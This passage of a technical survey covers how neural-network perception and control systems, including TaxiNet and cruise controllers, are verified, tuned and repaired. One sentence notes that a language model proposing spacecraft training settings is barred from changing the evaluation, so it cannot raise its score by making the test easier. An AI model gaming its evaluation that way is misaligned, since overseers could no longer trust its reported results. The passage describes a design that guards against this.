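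The aircraft gets into that state easily. When it is centred and straight, the network's errors make the controller turn right about 29% of the time. With the network's error rates, the model gives a failure probability of about 8% within two commands and 49% within ten. Păsăreanu and colleagues report the same trend, with the probability of violating the assumption approaching 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. A single command in this model can move the aircraft across a third of the taxiway, so these probabilities describe the model better than they describe a real aircraft. The method also handles finer divisions, computing the assumption for 101 position ranges in 82 seconds.

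### From error rates to a failure probability

No trained network is likely to satisfy a requirement on every image, so a designer may prefer to ask how often the system would fail. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated this by replacing TaxiNet's camera and network with a table of error rates. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and recorded how often it gave each estimate for each true state. They divided position into five ranges and heading into three, and the network chose the correct position range for 62% of images and the correct heading range for 70%. They combined these rates with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement. A probabilistic model checker then calculated the chance, over all possible runs, of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The calculation took less than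 a tenth of a second for a 30-step run.

A designer could also use this calculation in reverse, lowering individual error rates until the failure probability is acceptable, and give the resulting rates to whoever trains the network. The designer could start with the cases where the aircraft points right, since the error table shows that the network does worse on these than when the aircraft points left, possibly because of where the camera is mounted. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training on more of the kinds of scenarios that the network handles badly.

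They also added a check that rejects an image when the network's internal activity matches patterns associated with large errors, and has the system take another. The check rejected 18% of the images. Accuracy on the rest rose to 66% for position and 76% for heading, and the calculated failure probability fell. Because the error rates are estimated from a finite sample, they also computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

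A single table of rates hides differences between conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate tables for bright and dark scenes. In bright scenes, the network identified one combination of position and heading correctly 964 times and mistook it for a second combination 44 times. In dark scenes, the counts were 499 and 621. The method looks for a condition on the aircraft's likely states. When the condition holds, the chance of failure in the next stage must be below a chosen ε, and the condition must still hold after that stage, whichever lighting comes next. If a solver confirms both requirements, the chance of failure over N stages is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

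### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois starts from the errors a network makes and checks whether the system can tolerate them. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of possible estimates, and must meet two conditions. Conformance requires the network's estimate to fall in M(x) for every state and environment the contract covers. Correctness requires the system to satisfy its property whatever estimates from M(x) it receives. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

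Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, built such contracts for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera and must stay inside a shrinking series of boxes on its approach. They fitted the centre of M(x) to the network's average estimate and chose a radius wide enough to contain a set share of estimates. To establish at least 90% conformance with 99.9% confidence, allowing a sampling error ε of 1%, they needed

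*n = −ln(0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 samples.*

They then computed every path the aircraft could take under the contract. If some paths left the boxes, their algorithm divided the starting positions, removed lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor, and fitted the contract again.

After 12 rounds, it found a set of lighting conditions for which the contract was correct. The set excluded some conditions with nearly normal ambient light, because glare from a low sun hid the runway markings. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while eight of ten in the excluded conditions violated it. In a second case, a drone flying through a series of gates met its requirement in all 20 simulations within the accepted range of fog and light, and violated it in 19 of 20 outside that range.

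The proof of safety assumes that every estimate falls inside the contract. In the 30 landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates did, so about 14 per landing fell outside it. The proof therefore does not cover a typical landing, and most of the evidence that the aircraft lands safely comes from the simulations. The procedure also shrinks the environment model until the claim holds, rather than changing the weights.

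Later work uses contracts while the system is running. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) maps each estimate to its possible error, so that the controller can allow for it. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), Miao, Darir and Mitra infer the set of true states that could have produced an estimate and make the controller act on the riskiest one. In the braking car, the controller would assume the shortest plausible distance, which has the same effect as lowering w.

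The correction was tested on a simulated car that follows its lane and the vehicle ahead, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect estimates, the car was safe in all 54. With the real networks and no correction, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45, and those runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect estimates. In the 12 remaining failures, the true state had at some point fallen outside the inferred set, so the safety theorem did not apply.

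### Narrow requirements and persistent errors

A derived requirement can be correct and still impossible to meet. Suppose the braking car must also handle roads where it can brake at only 3.8 m/s². It then has to start braking between 54.6 m and 55 m from the obstacle. At 20 m/s it crosses that gap in about 0.02 seconds, so a camera that takes ten images a second would usually take no image within it. Training cannot fix this, but a different controller or a looser specification might.

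Requirements on error rates have a different weakness. An error rate is an average over images, so it does not show whether the errors occur together. With the original range of roads, the same camera takes at least six images while the car covers the 13 m between 55 m and 42 m, and one estimate of 40 m or less is enough to start braking. Suppose the estimate is too high on 10% of those images. If the errors are independent, six in a row happen once in a million approaches, but if fog causes them and lasts for the whole approach, the car brakes too late in one approach out of ten.

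Persistent errors can also make early braking less likely. Beyond 55 m, a single estimate of 40 m or less makes the car brake too early. If 1% of images produce such an estimate and the errors are independent, 50 images will include at least one error about 40% of the time. If each error instead lasts for the whole approach, the car brakes too early on only 1% of approaches.

The TaxiNet analysis from error rates draws each step's error independently. This matters most for the check that rejects images, because the system aborts after ten rejections in a row. If images are independent and 18% are rejected, ten images in a row are all rejected about three times in 100 million. If a smear on the lens spoils all ten, this could happen 18% of the time. A requirement that every estimate be tolerated does not depend on how errors are spread over time, but a trained network is least likely to meet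 this kind of requirement.

Both kinds of requirement depend on the environment model. If the slick road from the earlier example is possible, the car must start braking no later than 59.1 m and no earlier than 55 m. These limits conflict, so no estimate is tolerated. Changes in how things look, such as a new kind of weather, leave the set of tolerated outputs unchanged but can change how often the network's outputs fall within it. The TaxiNet error rates are based on the assumption that the mix of images never changes, and Li and colleagues make the same assumption about the samples behind their contracts.

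### Using the requirement in training

None of these projects trained a network on the requirement it derived. Li and colleagues changed the set of accepted environments, and Miao and colleagues corrected the network's estimates after it produced them. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work that used a contract to help design a drone's landing controller. In the assumption-generation work, the industry partner was using the derived specifications to help write requirements for the network, but Păsăreanu and colleagues left training to future research.

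They did describe what the training objective would look like. The network would no longer have to give the true state, and any answer the controller tolerates would count as correct. If the network assigns a probability p to each possible answer y, one way to write the loss for an image taken in state x is

*loss = −ln( sum of p(y) over all y in T(x) ).*

For an aircraft on the right and pointing right, the sum covers the three answers that lead to a left turn. For an aircraft that is centred and straight, it covers all nine, so the loss is zero whatever the network outputs. Training on this loss alone would therefore do nothing to stop an aircraft from weaving across the taxiway without leaving it. A designer who wanted a smoother ride could add a small penalty for ordinary inaccuracy. Păsăreanu and colleagues thought the extra freedom allowed by this loss might produce a better network.

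## Searching over training settings

A designer can also leave the training loss unchanged and search over training settings, such as the penalty for a collision. The designer then uses the property only to score finished models. Nothing in the loop has to be differentiable, and the designer can use a training program that someone else wrote.

The procedure nests training inside a search:

1. Propose settings h.
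2. Train a model with h and a random seed s, the number that starts the program's random-number generator. The result is a set of weights, θ(h, s).
3. Simulate the closed loop with those weights in many scenarios e.
4. Score h by how well the runs satisfy the property φ, repeating steps 2 and 3 with other seeds if the budget allows.
5. Use the scores so far to propose new settings, and stop when the budget runs out.

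A natural score is

*J(h) = share of pairs (s, e) for which the run of θ(h, s) in scenario e satisfies φ.*

As long as every run fails, this share is zero for all settings, and the satisfaction margin is a better guide.

*Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) describes this procedure for a spacecraft that learns to dock. Each step of the search is a full training run of several thousand episodes. The score can be the number of successful docks during training or the result of a separate test from various starting distances. The separate test is better for a safety property because it measures the final weights, while many of the docks during training come from earlier versions of the model.

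### Choosing what to try next

Random search draws each candidate independently of earlier results. If 5% of the possible combinations of settings are good, 50 random draws have a 92% chance of including at least one good one, regardless of how many settings are being searched. If only 0.1% are good, the chance drops to 5%.

Random draws can leave gaps and clusters, which Halton sampling avoids. To get the nth value between 0 and 1, the program writes n in some base, reverses the digits and puts them after the point. In base 2, the number 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. Lecture notes from the University of Southern Denmark list the first values as 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8, so each new value falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. Each additional setting uses its own base. Like random sampling, Halton sampling does not use the scores to choose values.

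The cross-entropy method uses the scores of earlier candidates to choose new ones. It draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution, keeps the best few, fits the distribution to those and draws again. Suppose the first batch contains 20 learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², and the best four have exponents of −3.9, −3.6, −3.5 and −3.0. Their mean is −3.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.32, so about two thirds of the next batch will lie between 0.00015 and 0.00067. VerifAI's version concentrates on values with low scores because it was built to find failures, according to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing scenarios that works with VerifAI. The method can narrow its search too soon around a setting that scored well by luck.

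Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all earlier results. For any untried settings, the model predicts a score and an uncertainty, assuming that similar settings give similar scores. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop: evaluate a few initial candidates, fit the model, evaluate the candidate that looks most worth trying, and refit.

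The arithmetic is simple after one result. Suppose the designer initially expects scores around 0, give or take 1, and expects noise from seeds and scenarios to have a standard deviation of 0.5. The first settings score 0.6. For settings whose true score has correlation c with that of the first, the model predicts

*mean = 0.8 · c · 0.6, standard deviation = √(1 − 0.8c²),*

where 0.8 is 1²/(1² + 0.5²), the share of the variation that is not noise. A simple rule then tries the settings with the highest mean plus β standard deviations.

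| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 s.d. | Mean + 0.5 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same settings again (c = 1) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.37 | 0.70 |
| Somewhat similar (c = 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.89 | 2.03 | 0.69 |
| Unrelated (c = 0) | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

With β = 2, the search next tries the somewhat similar settings, while with β = 0.5 it reruns the first ones to check the result. Even for settings already tried, the model predicts 0.48 rather than 0.6, because part of a good score is probably luck. Stenger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the final settings from those already evaluated, based on their expected score under the model.

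Bayesian optimisation is recommended when each evaluation takes a lot of computation and gives a noisy result, as a training run does. It usually handles up to some tens of numbers, and a neural network may have millions of weights, so it suits settings much better than weights. One of the solvers in *SMLP* also uses it to guide a search for hardware settings, and the solver's answers are still proved for the learned hardware model.

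### What the search costs

A search over 50 settings, with five seeds for each and 1,000 simulations of every trained model, requires 250 training runs and 250,000 simulations. If each training run takes two hours and each simulation takes 16 seconds, the search takes 500 hours of training and 1,111 hours of simulation, or 67 days on one machine. VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* gives 16 seconds as the simulated time for a run of its driving examples and warns that real time may be longer.

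Extra machines speed up some methods more than others. Random and Halton sampling can train all 250 models at once. Basic Bayesian optimisation waits for each score before it proposes the next settings, so it needs at least 50 two-hour rounds, however many machines there are.

Stopping poor candidates early saves a lot of computation. One schedule pauses every model a fifth of the way through training, runs 50 simulations and drops the worse half of the settings. Another trains one model per setting and tests it in 100 scenarios, then trains the remaining four seeds and runs the full 1,000 simulations for only the ten best settings.

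| Schedule | Training hours | Simulations | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in full | 500 | 250,000 | 1,611 |
| Drop half the settings a fifth of the way through | 300 | 137,500 | 911 |
| One seed first, then the ten best in full | 180 | 54,000 | 420 |

Ending trials early can discard good settings. A low learning rate may do poorly at first but give the best result in the end, and a setting that does badly with its first seed might have done well with the next four. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which trained programs to probe computer networks for weaknesses, gave each algorithm 250 trials of up to 5 million steps. It stopped a trial early if its result was worse than the median of previous trials at about the same point, but not before the second evaluation, at 2 million steps. Stopping a trial there saves 60% of its steps.

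Searches of this size are common in robotics. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports training 6,912 control policies for a simulated robot in a single sweep. It also reports a separate search over 100 combinations of settings, each scored across ten seeds.

### VerifAI's two studies

VerifAI was demonstrated on mountain car, a standard exercise in which the controller has to build up momentum to reach the top of a hill. Dreossi and colleagues searched over two settings, the training algorithm (from a fixed list) and the amount of training. VerifAI's falsifier searches for low scores, so they reversed the sign of the score to make a "violation" a controller that climbed the hill. The score was the reward supplied with the simulator, based on the distance from the goal, rather than a temporal-logic formula.

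The result was a table of settings that had produced successful controllers. Dreossi and colleagues say further analysis revealed which settings mattered most to training, but they don't name those settings. They also don't report how many settings they tried, how many worked, or whether any worked with a second seed. The tutorial's script runs 20 iterations by default.

With the sign reversed, the falsifier looks for a single success. If it had also searched over the car's starting position, it would have answered only the weaker question in *SMLP*'s "query" mode, which is whether some settings succeed from at least one starting position. It searched only over the settings, so the strength of the result depends on how many starting positions were used to score each controller, which the paper doesn't report.

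In the companion study, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network for 100,000 episodes to balance a pole on a cart. They then kept the network fixed and varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 samples. The property was a temporal-logic formula with slightly looser limits than those used in training. In the tutorial, the formula adds 0.1 m to the cart's 2.4 m limit and 0.01 radians (about half a degree) to the pole's 12-degree limit.

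The "model parameters" in the caption that reports the 38 failures are parameters of the simulated cart and pole, not the network's weights. The weights never changed, so this is a test of a finished model. It is also unclear whether 3.8% estimates a failure rate. The caption in Dreossi and colleagues' preprint describes random samples, but according to the text the reward guided the sampling, and a guided search finds failures more often than random sampling would.

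The mountain-car study supports the conference paper's priority claim only for training settings, and it used a reward instead of a formal property. Neither study chose a network's weights or used a temporal-logic formula to choose anything. VerifAI's design allows this, since a user can attach any score to any search method, but the paper has no example of it. According to the tutorial, neither study can easily be rerun at the moment because both rely on a package that doesn't support the version of TensorFlow the other examples need.

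### The same settings with another seed

Engineers have long used black-box search to tune ordinary controllers, where the same gains always give the same control law. In training, the same settings give different weights when the seed changes, because the seed affects the network's initial weights, the order of the data and the random actions a learner tries. "Safe settings" can therefore only mean settings that produce a safe model with high probability.

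An average over seeds can hide differences between the trained models. A pass rate of 98% might come from five models that each pass in 98% of scenarios, or from four that always pass and one that fails in 10% of scenarios. A designer who wants to know how a retrained model might perform should look at each model's results separately.

Testing with five seeds also gives little evidence of reliability. If all five models meet the specification, the settings' true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a success rate of at least 95% takes 59 seeds with no failures. A perfect record is even weaker evidence when it comes from a search over many settings. Suppose that each of the 50 settings produces an acceptable model only half the time. The chance that a given one passes with all five seeds is 1 in 32, but the chance that at least one of the 50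 does is 80%. The search would then probably return settings that passed with every seed but fail half the time.

Experiments show the same effect. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) tuned a program for solving logic problems on one problem with one seed. The program quickly got better on that seed, but the gain didn't carry over to 1,000 other seeds on the same problem. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) tuned learning programs on one, three or five seeds and tested the winning settings on five new ones. On one task, the best settings from one search method did more than four times worse on the new seeds. More tuning seeds helped only up to a point, and test results generally declined beyond three. The paper recommends tuning on several seeds and evaluating on separate ones.

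*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments comparing learning algorithms. The conclusions varied more when settings were chosen using three random seeds instead of 100. The safety studies below commonly use three seeds.

Much of this matters less to a designer who plans to ship one particular network. She can freeze its weights and test it on fresh scenarios. She needs that test anyway, because the best of 250 models owes its score partly to luck. The seed becomes a problem again when she retrains, for instance after collecting new data, and expects the old settings to produce another safe model.

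### Tuning for safety in recent work

Very few published searches over training settings seem to use a formal property as the score. Work from 2025 and 2026 tunes settings against simpler measures of safety, mostly by trying a few values of one or two settings.

Much of this work concerns constrained reinforcement learning, in which unsafe events add to a cost that the learner has to keep within a limit. A multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and training raises it while the cost is over the limit. The method in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a setting that caps this multiplier. On a simulated drone task, a cap of 2 led to a cost 13.32 times the limit, a cap of 5 reduced it to 0.23 times the limit, and a cap of 10 reduced it to zero. On a task where the cost was already low, a high cap could reduce the reward. This is good evidence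 that a single training setting can decide whether the finished model is safe, which is the main reason to search over settings.

The multiplier's starting value matters too. *CSPO* (2026) found that with PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method, a high starting value often made the learner too cautious, while a low one could cause long periods of violations. The paper's own method was less sensitive to the starting value.

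*SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a measure closer to a system-level specification, the share of episodes with no violations. Its one new setting, a "safety bias", controls a roughly linear trade-off between reward and safety cost. A light grid search covered values from 0.6 to 0.9, and the main experiments used 0.75 for every task. A designer with a fixed tolerance for failure could use such a trade-off to estimate how much reward she has to give up.

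Several of these studies are weakened by how few seeds they used. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) varied two safety settings on a simulated driving task and called performance robust over a fourfold range of one of them, but trained each version on a single seed to save computation. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) used three seeds for each of its combinations on the same task and counted how many of the three runs exceeded the cost budget. That count is more useful than an average cost, though it can take only four values.

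Other work includes safety in a combined score. *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) tuned a navigating robot with an automated search whose objective mixed task success, episode length, time-outs and collision rate. With such an objective, better exploration can offset extra collisions, a trade-off that a specification would not allow.

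Constrained Bayesian optimisation fits one statistical model to performance and another to the safety measure. It looks for the best performance among settings that keep the safety measure within a limit with at least a chosen probability. One common rule for choosing what to try next multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the limit holds. If settings A have an expected improvement of 2 and a 30% chance of being safe, and settings B have an expected improvement of 1 and a 90% chance, their values are 0.6 and 0.9, so the search tries B. It may try unsafe settings along the way, as long as the final ones are safe.

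Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every trial to be safe. It starts from settings known to be safe and tries new ones only where its confidence bounds indicate that they are safe too. Stenger and colleagues report that it has been used to tune controllers for quadrotors, a walking robot and other machines. They also report that most practical applications set the width of the bounds by rule of thumb, which often invalidates the theoretical guarantee. When training and testing happen in simulation, a crash harms nobody, so constrained Bayesian optimisation is enough. Neither method seems to have been applied to training settings under a temporal-logic property, although either could be.

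The work closest to a full property-directed loop still relied on people to adjust the training. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) tried to prove properties of a neural network that steers one spacecraft towards another. For many starting regions the proof failed and the verifier returned counterexamples. The researchers then changed the reward to favour heading straight for the goal and retrained the network. The new controller took more direct paths, which were easier to verify. Verification still took from 0.02 seconds to more than an hour per region, with a median of 1.76 seconds. An automated search could therefore check many candidates on the easy regions, but not on the hard ones near the goal.

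*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a language model to propose training settings for spacecraft that must approach or dock without entering keep-out zones. The language model may change only the listed settings, and it is given the permitted range of each but not which values are good. It cannot change the zones, the evaluation procedure or the penalty weight, so it cannot raise its score by making the test easier.

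## Retraining and repair from counterexamples

A search over training settings reduces each failed run to a low score. The run also contains details that may help explain the failure, such as the time of day or the aircraft's position on the runway. A designer can search for failing scenarios, look for what they have in common, generate training data with those features, then retrain the model and test it again.

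In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues proposed a way to retrain a network on counterexamples. Data augmentation adds examples to a training set, usually altered copies of existing images. Dreossi's group instead added images that the network had misclassified. One program generated road scenes, and a falsifier searched for scenes that the network got wrong. The group recorded these failures in an error table, with a row for each counterexample and a column for each semantic feature, meaning a property of the scene rather than of its pixels.

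VerifAI includes this method, and Dreossi and colleagues describe three ways to choose the new images. The designer can draw entries from the table at random, take the entries most similar to one another, or generate new scenes from the combinations of features that vary most among the failures. They report that retraining on counterexamples made the network more accurate.

Some misclassified images do the system no harm, so the falsifier has to run the whole system to find the failures that matter. In one simulated crash that Dreossi and colleagues found, a network that was supposed to measure the distance to some traffic cones detected an orange car instead, so the vehicle changed lanes too early. The car's colour was one of the features they varied, so an error table could show whether orange cars caused more crashes than others.

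### Finding out why TaxiNet failed

Fremont and colleagues took TaxiNet through one full round of falsification, diagnosis and retraining. Boeing initially withheld details of the training images from the team's Berkeley members, so they had to use the system's behaviour to find gaps in the training data. They started with the roughly 4,000 random runs described earlier, which varied six features of the scenario and failed 45% of the time.

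Each row of their error table held a scenario and its satisfaction margin. There were only six features, so they could plot the margin against each one and look for patterns. The system did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. When it started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway, it also veered off, with margins of around −30 m. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and the simulated images showed that the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings.

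The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the system did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. Brightness alone couldn't be the problem, because the network did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

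To test this explanation, they varied only the time of day, keeping the aircraft's starting position fixed and the sky clear. They ran each scenario with and without simulated shadows. The large afternoon swings in performance disappeared without shadows. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in the error table because the two sets of runs differed only in the shadows.

As described earlier, every failing run passed once the controller received the true position and heading. The network was therefore at fault, and the next step was to retrain it.

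### Retraining on broad data and on failures

For the first three retrained networks, Fremont and colleagues kept Boeing's training settings and the size of its data set, and changed only the images. They took one image from the start of each sampled scenario. The simulator has the aircraft's position, so it can label every image automatically.

| Training data | Runs satisfying the property | Runs leaving the runway |
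|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original images | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenarios | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenarios spread evenly by Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Replacing the original images with random scenarios accounted for 27 of the 31 percentage points of improvement. The same scenario program generated both these scenarios and the tests, so the training data now matched the test conditions. The differences between times of day disappeared for every cloud type, but the intersection remained a problem.

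For the last network in the table, half the training images came from between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway, up from a fifth, and 35% came from the first 400 m. The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Elsewhere on the runway, this network did worse than the other two retrained networks. Fremont and colleagues suggested that a larger training set might be needed.

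They chose these proportions by hand, but a search can also find the failures. They ran cross-entropy sampling on the network trained on random scenarios, without giving the sampler a map of the airport. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler put 95% of its starting positions between 1,200 and 1,600 m, and most of the rest in the first 200 m.

The obvious next step was to give an existing network more images of its failures. Fremont and colleagues tried this with the network that had scored 82%. They enlarged its training and validation sets by 20% and trained it for another 20 passes through the data. They repeated this with three kinds of extra image:

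| Extra images | Runs satisfying the property |
|---|---|
| More random scenarios | 85% |
| Failures found by cross-entropy sampling | 82% |
| The intersection only | 73% |

Both failure-focused networks did worse than the one trained on more random images, and the one trained on intersection images did worse than the network it started from. The same number of random images would have raised the score by three points. Without that comparison, the learned failures would seem to have had no effect.

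### Why training on failures can hurt

A network has one set of weights for all conditions, so training it on one kind of scene changes its estimates on others. If a type of failure accounts for 10% of runs, offsetting each percentage point lost on the other 90% takes a nine-point improvement on the failing 10%. The intersection images covered 200 m of a 2,000 m runway, so about a tenth of the test runs started there. Even if all of those runs had changed from passing to failing, the overall score would have dropped by only ten points. The actual score was 12 points below that of the network trained on more random images, so the aircraft must also have done worse elsewhere.

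Too many intersection images can't fully explain the 73% network's lower score. Adding 20% more images, all from that stretch, raised its share of the training set from 10% to 25%. The stretch also made up 25% of the images for the network that scored 86%, assuming an even spread within each section of the runway. But the researchers used the images differently. They trained the 86% network from scratch and validated it on random scenarios. The 73% network was already trained, and its validation set included the extra intersection images, so a version that did badly on the rest of the runway could still have scored well during training. They also appear to have trained only one network of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to the random seed.

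The image taken at the start of a failing run may also be the wrong one to train on. An aircraft that starts at 1,250 m may steer well until it reaches the intersection, but its training image shows an ordinary stretch of runway. The image at the intersection may contain too little information for any network to estimate the aircraft's position accurately.

A falsifier can also make the new data too narrow. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that when a specification combines several requirements, a search tends to keep violating the easiest one. Their tool sometimes picks a requirement at random and otherwise picks the most promising one. On eight control systems, its violations covered 137.7% more of the separate requirements than those found by a leading falsifier.

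By weighting the images, a designer can collect extra failures without changing what the training optimises. If the runway intersection supplies 25% of the images but accounts for 10% of real runs, each intersection image gets a weight of 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 and each of the others gets 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. Failures then count in proportion to how often they occur, but the network sees more varied examples of them. If leaving the runway is much worse than drifting, she may still want to give the intersection extra weight. She should then test the rest of the runway separately, because the overall score can improve even if performance there gets worse.

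### Correcting a control decision

TaxiNet's network estimates position, so every image has a correct answer. A network that issues commands is harder to retrain because nobody can say what the correct acceleration was at 3.2 seconds. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRepair*, search for a command sequence that would have made the run safe and use it as the correct answer. Their method has five steps:

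1. Run the system in many scenarios and use the satisfaction margin to identify the failures.
2. In each failed run, find the violation episode, which is the stretch of time during which the system breaks the requirement.
3. Search for a replacement for part of the command sequence. It must begin no later than the episode begins and end no later than the episode ends.
4. Rerun the scenario, with the network in control before and after the replacement. If the run violates the requirement again, repeat from step 2.
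5. Add the states and commands from the corrected run to the training data and retrain the network.

For example, a car with adaptive cruise control gets too close to the car in front because it brakes too late. The violation episode begins when the gap becomes too small, but the bad decision came earlier, so the replacement starts before the episode and has the car brake sooner.

The search describes each replacement by six numbers, two for its start and end times and four for its shape. A genetic algorithm keeps 40 candidates and improves them over ten generations by combining and mutating them. It looks for a large satisfaction margin and a small change to the original commands, and it returns a range of compromises between the two. Lyu and colleagues tried picking the replacement that only just satisfied the requirement, the one closest to the original commands, or a random safe one.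 Correcting one failed run took between three and ten minutes on average, depending on the system.

The method was tested on six controllers, two each for cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and a water tank. For each controller, 10,000 sampled runs were used to find failures for retraining and another 1,000 for testing. The table gives the percentage of test runs that were safe.

| Controller | Original | Only just safe | Closest to original | Random safe choice |
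|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

For each controller, the best of the three ways of picking replacements raised the safety rate by 0.4 to 14.2 points. However, six of the 18 retrained controllers were less safe than the originals, two from each way of picking replacements. A designer would have to try all three methods and compare them. Comparing them on the retraining scenarios would have worked here, because for every controller the method that did best on those scenarios also did best on the test runs.

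The worst result was for the first cruise controller, whose safety rate fell from 97.4% to 76.0%. At least 214 of the 1,000 test runs must have gone from safe to unsafe. Lyu and colleagues say that the quality of the retraining may be one cause. Another may be that the search picks each replacement using the future behavior of the car in front, which the network doesn't have when it acts. Two runs could therefore reach almost the same state but receive different corrections, and a network trained on both may learn a compromise that suits neither.

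Lyu and colleagues also compared other aspects of performance, such as how far the car travelled and how smoothly it accelerated, and most changed little. The second fuel controller became safer but kept the air-to-fuel ratio further from its target. They measured regressions in safety by the overall safety rate, in which runs that became safe can offset runs that became unsafe.

### Changing a few weights

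Retraining can change every weight in a network, whereas repair methods for image classifiers often change only the weights most likely to have caused the error. *Arachne Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that uses the network's inputs and outputs to find such weights, then searches for better values. On average, its repairs also corrected 61.3% of misbehaviour that was not used in the search.

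*Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to controllers. Its method, ContrRep, takes a specification, a set of test scenarios and a list of suspicious weights, but does not need the correct commands. It scores each candidate repair by the share of tests it passes. Each suspicious weight can range from half to double its original value. The differential evolution algorithm creates new candidates by adding the difference between two existing candidates to a third, and keeps the changes that improve the score.

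A talk on the method by Lyu, Zhang and colleagues includes an example with eight tests:

| Test | Original margin | Margin after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | still passes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | still passes |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | still passes |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | broken |
| 5 | −7 | 1 | repaired |
| 6 | −3 | 4 | repaired |
| 7 | −1 | −3 | still fails |
| 8 | −4 | −2 | still fails |

The score rises from four passes to five, so the search ranks the new weights higher even though they break a test that the old weights passed by a wide margin. ContrRep has no rule that rejects candidates for breaking a passing test, but a designer who can't accept this could add one.

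With ten suspicious weights, the search scores 50 candidates on 100 tests in each of 50 generations, for a total of 250,000 simulations. A faster version runs the failing tests in order, starting with the narrowest failure, and stops at the first one that still fails, assuming that the worse failures would fail too. It then runs the passing tests, starting with the narrowest pass, and stops at the first one that still passes, assuming that the tests passed by wider margins would pass too.

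In the example, the fast version would run only tests 7 and 2 and give the new weights a score of four, missing both repairs and the broken test. In the experiments, the fast version cut the number of simulations by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3, but usually found somewhat worse repairs.

Lyu and colleagues took two cruise controllers and two fuel controllers that passed all 100 tests and damaged ten random weights in each, which lowered the pass rates to between 20% and 52%. When ContrRep was given exactly those ten weights to repair, it raised the average pass rates to about 81% for both cruise controllers and to 72% and 73% for the two fuel controllers. It may have been unable to restore the original weights because the damage could change a weight's sign or make it several times larger, and the search could not reverse either change.

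Repairs to the cruise controllers broke almost no passing tests, but repairs to the fuel controllers broke up to 36% of them. In one case, the list included the ten damaged weights and two healthy ones. On average, the search then repaired 21 of 65 failing tests but broke 12 of 35 passing ones, so the pass rate rose only from 35% to 44%.

These results give little evidence of how well ContrRep would repair a controller that had simply trained badly. Such a controller's faults might be spread over hundreds of weights, and the designer would have to find them first. Lyu and colleagues also measured the repairs on the same 100 tests that guided the search, so their results don't show whether the repairs work in new scenarios.

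### Repairs that stay local

A repair that changes shared weights is hard to confine to the failing scenarios. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) notes that changing even a few neurons usually affects a network's response everywhere, which can undo an earlier proof of safety. One alternative is to change the network's outputs only in particular situations.

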